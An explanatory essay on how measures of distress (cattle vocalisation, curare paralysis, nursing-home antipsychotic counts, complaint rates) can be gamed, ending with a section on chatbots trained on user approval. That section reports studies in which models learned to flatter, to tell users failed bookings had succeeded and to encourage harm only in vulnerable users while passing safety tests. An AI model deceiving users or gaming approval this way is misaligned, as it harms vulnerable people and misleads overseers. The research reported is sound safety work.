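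Plants lowered their vocalisation scores largely by treating the cattle better. *Cattle vocalizations are associated with handling and equipment problems* (Grandin, 2001) describes changes at five plants. One reduced the voltage of its prod. Three lit a dark entrance or put a false floor under a conveyor so that cattle no longer saw a drop beneath them. Fewer animals then refused to move, so workers used the prod less. The fifth reduced the pressure of a neck restraint, and the share of cattle vocalising there fell from 23% to zero. The average across all five plants fell from 12.8% to 0.8%.

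The director of the hypothetical hospital paid to mask suffering because that was cheaper than relieving it. At the plant, relief could cost as little as a lamp, and cows can't be persuaded to keep quiet to improve the results. Auditors must also record why each animal vocalised, so the plant knows what to fix.

The score still misses most of the distress. At the plant where workers prodded 90% of the cattle and 32% vocalised, at least 58% of the animals must have felt the prod silently. The measure worked because bad handling made some cattle bellow, but silence didn't show that the others were comfortable. It also has gaps that a plant could exploit. Sounds in the stockyards don't count, so leaving cattle there without shade wouldn't worsen a plant's score. Auditors can disregard a sound they judge unrelated to anything unpleasant, and workers may put their prods away while an auditor is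 watching.

### Paralysing a conscious animal

A measure based on movement would miss the pain of an animal restrained by electro-immobilisation. RSPCA Australia, an animal welfare charity, explains that the technique sends a low-voltage current along the animal's spine, either between clips at the head and tail or from a probe in the anus. The muscles lock, but the current doesn't reach the brain, so the animal stays conscious and can feel pain. Farmers use the technique mainly on cattle, for dehorning, castration and branding, and argue that it is faster and safer for handlers and animals.

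Immobilising an animal with an electric current gives no pain relief. The charity warns that it can interfere with breathing and the heart, and that farmers may see less need for a painkiller when the animal isn't struggling. Sheep avoid the current when they have a choice, which suggests that it is itself unpleasant. If an inspector scored castration by how much the calves kicked, a farm that immobilised them this way could get a perfect score while making the procedure worse for them.

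Some slaughterhouses apply a similar current after stunning to stop the animal's legs from kicking. According to Grandin's *Electric Stunning of Cattle*, this is no substitute for a proper stun, which must send current through the brain and cause a seizure. An effective stun makes the body go rigid and then the legs paddle, and the immobilising current hides both signs. Inspectors must therefore have the current turned off before checking whether an animal is regaining consciousness.

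### Curare

Doctors met the same problem with curare, a plant poison that hunters in South America put on their arrows. It blocks the signal from nerve to muscle and kills by stopping breathing. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Doctor says relax* describes how, early in the nineteenth century, Charles Waterton and Benjamin Brodie gave the drug to a donkey and kept her alive by pumping air into her lungs with bellows until it wore off.

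The French physiologist Claude Bernard began experimenting with curare on frogs in 1844. In one test he tied off the blood vessels to a muscle so that the poison couldn't reach it. The rest of the frog was paralysed, but that muscle still contracted when he stimulated its nerve, so curare had left the nerve working. Bernard wrote that curare only looks like an anaesthetic: "The animal feels, but cannot show it." The isolated forearm technique applies the same method to surgical patients, using a cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of the forearm.

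Surgeons nevertheless had good reason to want curare. Without it, anaesthetists had to give so much ether or other anaesthetic to relax a patient's abdomen that it could damage the heart, liver or kidneys. In 1942 Harold Griffith and Enid Johnson used purified curare during an appendix operation, and other hospitals soon followed. Because curare relaxed the muscles, patients could have a lighter and safer anaesthetic. But it also meant that patients who were given too little anaesthetic could no longer flinch.

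*Curare*, a paper by Hale from the 1940s, describes how doctors at the Cleveland Clinic used the drug. It took effect within two to four minutes, weakening the eyelids and slackening the face before the limbs, so an observer watching for a grimace would have lost that sign early. Hale wrote that curare was unsatisfactory on its own, partly because of the patient's discomfort, and his colleagues used it only alongside an anaesthetic. Some other doctors believed it dulled pain or consciousness. In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith and his colleagues published an experiment in which Smith was completely paralysed with curare and given no anaesthetic. Once he could speak again, he reported that he had been fully conscious and able to feel pain throughout.

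A painkiller, a sedative and a paralysing drug can all leave a patient lying quietly, for quite different reasons.

| Drug | Pain | Awareness | Movement and cries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, such as morphine | Reduced | Largely intact at ordinary doses | Still possible |
| Sedative, such as midazolam | May be as bad as before while the patient is aware | Reduced, or lost at high doses | Reduced |
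| Paralysing drug, such as curare | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced or absent |

A painkiller relieves pain, whereas a paralysing drug only masks it. A sedative may mask pain or remove awareness altogether, depending on the dose. A large dose of a painkiller such as morphine also sedates, and general anaesthesia often combines all three types of drug.

### Antipsychotics in nursing homes

A person with dementia who can't say that her hip hurts may shout, or hit the carer who tries to dress her. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites Australian records in which assessors identified pain in 65.6% of people referred for behaviour such as agitation and aggression. If staff think the shouting is a psychiatric symptom, they may ask a doctor for an antipsychotic, a drug developed for illnesses such as schizophrenia. Many antipsychotics are sedating, so she may well become quieter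 and score lower on PAINAD even though the drug doesn't treat her hip. American regulators warned in 2005 that these drugs also increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. In 17 trials lasting about ten weeks on average, roughly 4.5% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 2.6% on a placebo.

In 2012 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a campaign to reduce antipsychotic use in nursing homes. It published the share of each home's long-stay residents who were taking the drugs, and in 2015 added this measure to the star ratings that families use to choose a home. The national figure fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to below 15% by 2018. But the measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette syndrome, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. If 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, its score is 20%. If a doctor then records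 schizophrenia for 10 of those 20 without changing anyone's medication, the score falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%.

Schizophrenia seldom begins in old age. In 2021 the inspector general of the US health department reported that nearly a third of the long-stay residents whom nursing homes had listed as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no Medicare claims for treatment of it. A second report, in 2022, found that the number of these unsupported diagnoses rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of the residents had such a diagnosis. Some may have been clerical errors or real illnesses missing from the claims, but neither easily explains such a steep rise or its concentration in a few homes.

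The 2022 report also used prescription records, which a new diagnosis cannot alter. The share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics had indeed fallen, from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019. Over the same period, the share on anticonvulsants, many of which are sedating, rose from 28% to 40%, and about 80% of residents were taking a psychiatric or other mind-altering drug throughout. Anticonvulsants can treat epilepsy and nerve pain, so some of the increase may have helped people. The rest may have come from using anticonvulsants as sedatives in place of antipsychotics, which CMS was counting.

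CMS announced in January 2023 that it would audit schizophrenia diagnoses and cut the star ratings of nursing homes that had recorded them wrongly. In 2025 it said it would start calculating the measure from insurance claims as well as the homes' own reports.

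## What do choices and complaints reveal?

A nursing home resident too drowsy to shout about her sore hip may still refuse to walk on it. Revealed distress is suffering that observers infer from such choices: what a person or animal makes sacrifices to avoid, flees, seeks help for or complains about. The idea resembles "revealed preference", which economists infer from what people buy. Unlike a grimace, a choice can show how much someone will give up to escape. But choices also depend on the alternatives, so whoever controls the alternatives can change the choice without relieving any suffering.

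### What a mink will pay

Farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long, while wild mink swim, dive and patrol territories of one to four kilometres. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, tested whether farmed mink still want to do these things. They gave each of 16 mink seven extra compartments, including one with a pool, one with a second nest, one with toys and one left empty. To enter a compartment, the mink had to push open a door, which the researchers made heavier in steps, from no added weight to 1.25 kilograms.

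The weight acts as a price. Economists measure how strongly demand depends on price by its elasticity,

E = change in log(visits) / change in log(price).

If doubling the door's weight halves a mink's visits, E is −1. If it reduces them by only a tenth, E is about −0.15, which suggests the mink badly wants what is behind the door. Visits to the pool fell least as the doors got heavier, and the mink pushed heavier doors to reach it than to reach anything else.

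The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours. Cortisol in their urine rose by 34% without the pool and 50% without food, but did not rise without the second nest or the empty compartment. Mink that became more active without the pool tended to have a bigger rise in cortisol, so exertion may explain part of the rise. Still, the two results together are good evidence that losing the pool frustrated them.

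These mink had spent weeks with a pool, however, and mink that have never swum may not miss swimming. A fur farm can also avoid such evidence, because mink can't show demand for something unless they are given a door to push to reach it.

### Do lame chickens choose painkillers?

Chickens bred for meat often go lame. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) taught lame and healthy birds to distinguish two feeds by colour, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. When the birds could eat from both, lame ones ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did, and the lamest chose the highest proportion of it. *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* describes an earlier experiment in which lame birds took about 34 seconds to finish an obstacle course without carprofen and 18 seconds with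 it. Healthy birds took 11 seconds either way.

The feeding result is open to doubt. Caplen, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness*, point out that the lame birds had no more carprofen in their blood at the end than the healthy ones, which is odd if they had been seeking it out. Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens’ performance*, add that a later study failed to reproduce the result. In their own tests, carprofen didn't make lame birds cross an obstacle more often, but it did make them stand for longer in shallow water before sitting down. The drug also reduces inflammation, so some birds might have moved better because their joints were less swollen. The case that lameness hurts is fairly strong, but it rests on more than the birds'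 choice of feed.

According to the review *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents drank more of the opioid fentanyl when they had painful inflammation, but not when they had nerve damage, which causes pain that opioids relieve less well. If they had wanted only the drug's pleasure, the type of injury should not have mattered.

### Places that animals avoid

An animal can also show what it felt by where it later chooses to go. In a conditioned place preference test, researchers give it a painkiller in one chamber and an inactive substance in another, then let it move freely between them. *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain* (2009), a study of rats, explains that a drug animals don't otherwise find rewarding should make a place attractive only if it relieved pain there. The test can therefore detect a constant ache that produces no flinch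 or cry.

*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes an experiment in which octopuses with acid injected into an arm came to prefer the chamber where they had received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, while uninjured ones did not. But no injured octopuses went through the same procedure with salt water instead of lidocaine, so the preference may not have been due to the drug.

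The reverse test, conditioned place aversion, pairs a chamber with something unpleasant. Dairy farmers often disbud calves, which means burning out their horn buds with a hot iron. In *Calf aversion to hot-iron disbudding*, calves avoided the pen where they had been disbudded and kept for the next six hours, even though they had been there only once. They had received a local anaesthetic but no longer-lasting painkiller. Ledger, Ede and colleagues (2026), in *Calves disbudded with local nerve block and analgesic show conditioned place aversion*, tested 37 calves that received both drugs. Each calf spent six hours in one compartment after disbudding and six hours in another on a control day, two days before or after the procedure. Later it could move freely between the two compartments for 30 minutes.

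Calves whose control day came first showed no aversion to the disbudding compartment, so the drugs may have worked well. But in one of the two experiments, the eight calves whose control day came after disbudding spent about 20 of the test's 30 minutes in the compartment where they had been burned. Someone who saw only this test might have concluded that they enjoyed disbudding. Ledger and colleagues suggest that the painkiller had worn off by the control day, so the calves were in more pain then than just after the procedure.

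That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The calves showed no preference in which compartment they entered first or where they lay down. They had also watched another calf being disbudded on their control day, which may have upset them. Either way, a place test only ranks two experiences against each other, so a company that wanted its procedure to pass could compare it with something worse.

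### Sheep that could not struggle

A choice test can reveal distress that paralysis hides, because the animal makes its choice while it is free to move. This makes the test useful for assessing electro-immobilisation, which, as RSPCA Australia explains, locks an animal's muscles but leaves it conscious.

In one experiment, 36 ewes walked one at a time into a Y-shaped passage. One arm led to an electro-immobiliser, which stiffened a ewe's whole body for five seconds. The other led to a table that squeezed her and tilted her on her side for 15 seconds. On the last practice run, before anyone had used either device on them, 26 ewes went to the immobiliser's side. Once they had tried both, they chose the table 90 times and the immobiliser 15 times, and 26 times they chose neither within five minutes. Of the 18 ewes that tried the immobiliser first, six then refused food, while all 18 that tried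 the table first ate.

The sheep might have disliked the needle and clip that deliver the current, rather than the current itself. Rushen (1986), in *Aversion of sheep to electro-immobilization and physical restraint*, tested this by restraining some sheep with the electrodes attached but no current. Sheep that had received the current were more reluctant to go back. Rushen and Congdon (1986), in *Relative aversion of sheep to simulated shearing with and without electro-immobilisation*, handled sheep as if shearing them. Those immobilised during the handling slowed down most on later runs towards the shed, though they could hardly have struggled while it was happening.

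How much sheep dislike the current is less certain. When Rushen and Congdon let 12 sheep choose between the current and being partly shorn for the same length of time, the sheep chose shearing 90 times and the current 54 times. The preference was clear but modest, and the current was low. Grobler (2018), in *The Animal Welfare Aspects of the Use of Electro-Immobilisation in Livestock*, reviewed 20 studies and found that animals tend to avoid the technique when given a choice. She rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the studies were small and poorly reported. Some manufacturers present their devices as an alternative to anaesthesia, but she found no scientific support for this.

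### Why complaints rise and fall

People can complain as well as walk away. The number of complaints that an organisation records is roughly

C = N × p × q,

where N is the number of people with a grievance, p is the share of them who complain, and q is the share of complaints that staff record. Only N has anything to do with how badly people are being treated.

Sometimes the total rises mainly because N does. LBC's *Complaints to watchdog about water firms hit highest increase in 20 years* reports that complaints to the English and Welsh water watchdog rose by 84% in a year, after the regulator had allowed steep price rises. Most of the additional complaints were about bills. In other cases p and q matter more. Complaints against the police in England and Wales rose by 15% in 2025–26, to 108,897, but the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) warned against assuming that dissatisfaction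 had grown by as much. Many forces had become better at recording complaints, and AI tools had made them easier to write.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England received 256,777 written complaints in 2024–25, 24% more than ten years earlier, according to *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025) by the patients' organisation Healthwatch. Polling for Healthwatch's *A pain to complain* (2025) suggests that this count misses most grievances. About 24% of adults said they had experienced poor NHS care in the past year. Of these, 56% did nothing and only 9% complained formally. Among those who didn't complain, about a third thought the NHS would not respond effectively and 30% thought it would not consider their concern serious enough. One in five feared that complaining would affect their treatment, according to Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system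 lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025).

The share who complain after poor care had apparently fallen from 39% in 2014, according to an article by Healthwatch England in the HSJ, a magazine for health managers. If that share had fallen so far while complaints rose by 24%, poor care would have become more than five times as common, which is hard to believe. The poll and the official count probably measure different things. England has about 45 million adults, so the poll implies roughly a million formal complaints a year, four times the official number. Some people may have called an informal complaint formal, and the NHS may have failed to record some formal complaints.

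Some people don't know that they can complain, or to whom. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually* reports 368 complaints in 2025–26 from people in England who pay for their own care, which the ombudsman considers too few given how many people do so. Counts of calls to helplines also miss people. A woman whose partner checks her phone may not dare to ring. A helpline that counts only the calls it answers can report less demand after cutting its staff.

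An organisation can reduce complaints without treating anybody better. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients badly, 100 of them complain, and staff record every complaint. If the hospital replaces its online form with a desk that opens only on Tuesday mornings, the number who complain might halve to 50. If staff then log half of those complaints as "enquiries", the recorded total falls to 25. A hospital that makes complaining easier will look worse, even if its care is improving. Regulators can guard against this by polling patients who didn't complain, as Healthwatch did.

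### Leaving, and being unable to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and complaining as the two main ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. People usually give up more by leaving than by complaining, so leaving is stronger evidence of suffering. A nurse who gives up her salary, pension and friends to escape a bullying manager probably has a serious reason. But people also leave good jobs for better ones, and many miserable people stay because they have children to feed. Prisoners, young children and residents of locked dementia wards can't leave.

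An institution can quickly improve its figures on how many people leave by making it harder to leave. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall. Departures then fell sharply because guards would shoot people who tried to cross. Employers can reduce resignations by milder means, such as holding workers' passports or making them repay training costs if they resign.

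### Suicide statistics

Researchers sometimes use suicide rates to compare distress in different countries, professions or prisons. But most people who suffer severely do not take their own lives, and suicide rates depend on more than how much people are suffering. In England and Wales, annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide became more common in most of Europe. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew attributed the fall to household gas becoming far less poisonous. If they are right, the fall doesn't show that fewer people were in despair.

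Suicide figures depend on how officials classify deaths. Until 2018, coroners in England and Wales had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt before they could record a suicide. Now they only have to find it more likely than not, so the recorded rate could rise even if the true rate stayed the same. Suicide was also a crime there until 1961, which gave bereaved families a reason to hope for a different verdict.

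A prison service could use this uncertainty to make its record look better. Suppose it records ten suicides and four deaths of undetermined intent in one year, then six suicides and eight undetermined deaths the next. Suicides appear to have fallen by 40%, but the two categories total 14 in both years. The Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, makes this harder by including most undetermined deaths in its suicide figures. Its figures would still leave out a suicide that a coroner had recorded as an accident.

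### Drapetomania

People who fled slavery in the American South risked whipping, attack by dogs and sale away from their families. By the logic of the mink experiment, their willingness to take these risks shows how strongly they wanted to escape. The law treated their flight as an offence against their owners, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished anyone who helped them. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor who defended slavery, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania, from the Greek for "runaway" and "madness".

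Cartwright blamed the illness on cruel owners and on those who treated enslaved people as equals. He recommended decent food and housing, but also advised whipping people who seemed "sulky and dissatisfied without cause" to stop them from running away. He described a second disease that supposedly made enslaved people careless at work and insensitive to pain during punishment. With these two diagnoses, he denied that running away was evidence of suffering and dismissed the pain of punishment.

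Some of Cartwright's contemporaries saw that his explanation was wrong. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted noted in 1856 that white indentured servants had often run away too, and joked that the disease must have come from Europe. The number of escapes was also misleading. The 1850 census counted 1,011 people who had escaped slavery that year and not been recaptured, about one in 3,200 of those enslaved. Patrols, distance and family ties kept the rate low, so it was no evidence that the others were content.

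### A sane general in a psychiatric hospital

The Soviet Union used psychiatry against people who complained about the state. Pyotr Grigorenko, a former major general, campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland. In 1969 the authorities arrested him and sent him to psychiatrists in Tashkent, who found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where psychiatrists diagnosed a paranoid disorder with "reformist ideas". He remained in confinement until 1974. After he moved to the United States, American psychiatrists examined him at his request and found no mental illness.

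Doctors diagnosed other dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a category broad enough to include people without hallucinations or other obvious signs of psychosis. They could count a patient's insistence that he was well as a further symptom. They gave some dissidents antipsychotic drugs, or injections of sulphur in oil that caused fever and severe pain. Such treatment could stop patients from complaining while adding to their suffering. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the abuse in 1977, and Soviet delegates acknowledged it in 1989.

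A person can be mentally ill and also have good reason to complain, so a diagnosis isn't suspicious merely because the patient is a dissident. A useful test is whether independent doctors would still make the diagnosis if they disregarded the complaint. Drapetomania fails this test because its defining symptom was running away from slavery.

### Wanting less

People may also stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, the philosopher Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference. It forms without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to live with less. If people's wants have adapted in this way, satisfying them is a poor guide to whether their circumstances are fair.

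The economist Amartya Sen illustrated the problem with a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, though widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had learned to accept their condition. Some may instead have felt worse than they were willing to tell a surveyor. Either way, a government that gave out medical care based on complaints would have sent nearly all of it to the men.

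The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. Men who started in the same job could move up to better-paid work moulding bricks, but women could not. Jayamma did not protest, and seemed to regard this as how things were. Nussbaum argues that governments should therefore secure certain basic opportunities for everybody, whether or not people ask for them.

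Critics reply that this invites paternalism, because officials could dismiss any preference they disliked as adaptive. The philosopher H. E. Baber argues that a woman in Jayamma's position may very much want better work but see that demanding it would get her nowhere. The problem would then be her options rather than her preferences. The critics' worry has some force, since Cartwright also claimed to know better than the people whose choices he was explaining.

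Jayamma's case shows where each side is right. If an official decided that carrying bricks was degrading and banned women from the kiln, she would lose her income, even if her preference had been adaptive. If he took her silence as proof that she was content, he would do nothing, and her back would go on hurting. He could instead make the kiln offer women training in moulding at the same pay as men, and leave her free to refuse. That would help her whether she had always wanted the work or came to want it only once it was possible. If she refused, he still couldn't be sure that she was content, since she might fear the foreman or doubt that the offer would last. But her refusal would be better evidence than her silence, and she would still have her job.

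## What do AI systems do when trained on signs of approval or distress?

Chatbot users can press a thumbs-up or a heart to approve of a reply, or a thumbs-down to complain about it. The owner of a brick kiln would have to read his workers' complaints and decide what to do about them, but an AI developer can feed users' ratings straight into training, which makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of reply that people approve of. Training then optimises for approval as a proxy for having helped the user.

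### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

Chatbots run on language models, programs that write text by predicting which words come next. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then refine its replies by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, software scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company, which makes ChatGPT, combines scores for several qualities, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

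Most users never rate anything. At Meta, users gave a heart to only about one chatbot reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by collecting a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and training a second model to estimate how likely any reply was to get one. That model could then score replies that no user had seen.

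A thumbs-up is a kind of self-report, similar to an answer in an experience-sampling study, except that users choose when to give one and rarely do. It rates the reply rather than the user's state, so a user may give a thumbs-up while in tears. A man who asks whether he should quit his job may like an encouraging answer and regret following it a month later. Users also can't mark a reply down for a falsehood they haven't noticed.

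### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what training on user approval can produce. The researchers started with a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies that got a thumbs-down less likely, and they repeated this until approval stopped rising.

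The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could win approval. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to disapprove if the chatbot mentioned the error. In the third, users were wondering whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and later gave better ratings if they had tried it and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

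Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot began encouraging drug use, and the booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot that gave advice on risky behaviour left out the dangers, and the political one agreed even with extreme views. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2, developed similar behaviour.

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixture of users. Only 2% approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% came across as independent and preferred sound advice. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave sensible advice to everyone else. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

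Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice, and the other 20, who are vulnerable, approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it prefers gets all 1,000. It would also be hard to catch, because an inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

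Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model did score better on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been more confident in a model that was still harmful. The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it led to a subtler problem in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

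The experiment shows that even a very small number of these users in training can produce a chatbot that harms them while its average behaviour looks fine. It can't show how common such people are, because the researchers invented the users and decided what they would reward.

### Training on real users

Han and colleagues tested their heart-predicting model on real people. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to win hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. New users who gave more hearts were also somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The researchers then trained two versions on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each, and compared them with a version whose training ignored hearts.

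| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training on hearts therefore made farewells more common. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary version.

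In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user says the day is going badly. The ordinary chatbot offers sympathy and asks what is on the user's mind. The reply predicted to be more likely to get a heart leaves out that question, adds that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of places to get help. The list might be valuable in a crisis, but someone who was merely having a bad day would be less likely to say why.

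The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. Even if every additional heart came from someone who felt better, the hearts would give no information about the people who received the other 99,872 replies.

Meta trained the chatbot characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions. To judge each one, the developers used models that predicted which of two replies people would prefer. One of these, trained on users' conversations, rated the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. Another, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. When the twelfth version went live, active users' engagement with it fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a preference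 rate above 65% as a warning.

They also decided not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictions favoured flattery.

People can also approve of conversations that may leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In about one in 1,300, the chatbot's replies had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that government agents were following the user.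 In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions.

Most of these conversations show only potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards. But a few users came back to say they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written for them. Any thumbs-up they had given at the time would still count as a success.

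### OpenAI withdraws an update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most users. The update made the model too agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI, the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

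OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account a few days later said the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they had probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change on its own, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

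OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the model. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

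### Advice that makes people feel right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed what people had done 49% more often than humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

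They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Those who got the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't protect them from its influence.

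Although the title mentions dependence, Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people said, just after a single session, that they would return. They also compared agreement with disapproval, so the results don't show how either would compare with neutral advice. Still, the experiment separates whether people like a response from whether it does them good, which a thumbs-up doesn't. A man who has shouted at his sister may feel better that evening if a chatbot tells him he was right, and rate it highly. If he then doesn't apologise, he may lose her company for years. His sister is also hurt, but she can't rate the chatbot, so the score doesn't include her suffering.

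### How ChatGPT detects distress

Developers can also look for signs of distress in what users write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 clinicians to describe what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. OpenAI then trained the model to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis lines, professionals or others they trust.

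OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The company warned that the figures could change significantly as its methods improved, because such conversations are rare and a detector that catches a useful share of them will also flag people who are not at risk. The figures also miss people who are thinking of suicide but don't mention it.

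In the same report, OpenAI said that after an update in October 2025, replies that fell short of the desired behaviour were 65% to 80% less common than with the August version of the model, depending on the type of conversation. It did not give the rates themselves, so poor replies could have fallen from 10 in every 100 to 3, or from 50 to 15.

This figure is based on grades of what ChatGPT wrote, not on whether users suffered less. Suppose a woman writes that she has been saving up pills. If ChatGPT responds kindly, asks whether she is safe and gives her the number of a crisis line, the reply may get full marks. The grade doesn't depend on whether she calls, whether anyone answers or how she feels afterwards.

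There are still good reasons to want better replies, since careful ones probably help some people and encouraging someone's delusions can hurt them. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones, and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. But the clinicians were also judging text, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

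The automated tests are easier to pass than their scores might suggest. OpenAI reported that the new model complied with the desired behaviour in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives matching scores of 0.926 and 0.273, apparently from the same test. In the test it describes, a reply passes if a grading model finds no content that the company's policies forbid, so a vague reply that changed the subject might pass.

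OpenAI has since extended this work to risks that emerge gradually. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also announces a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. By then, a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. Such lawsuits give a company a strong reason to make its replies look responsible, and replies that look responsible are often, but not always, helpful.

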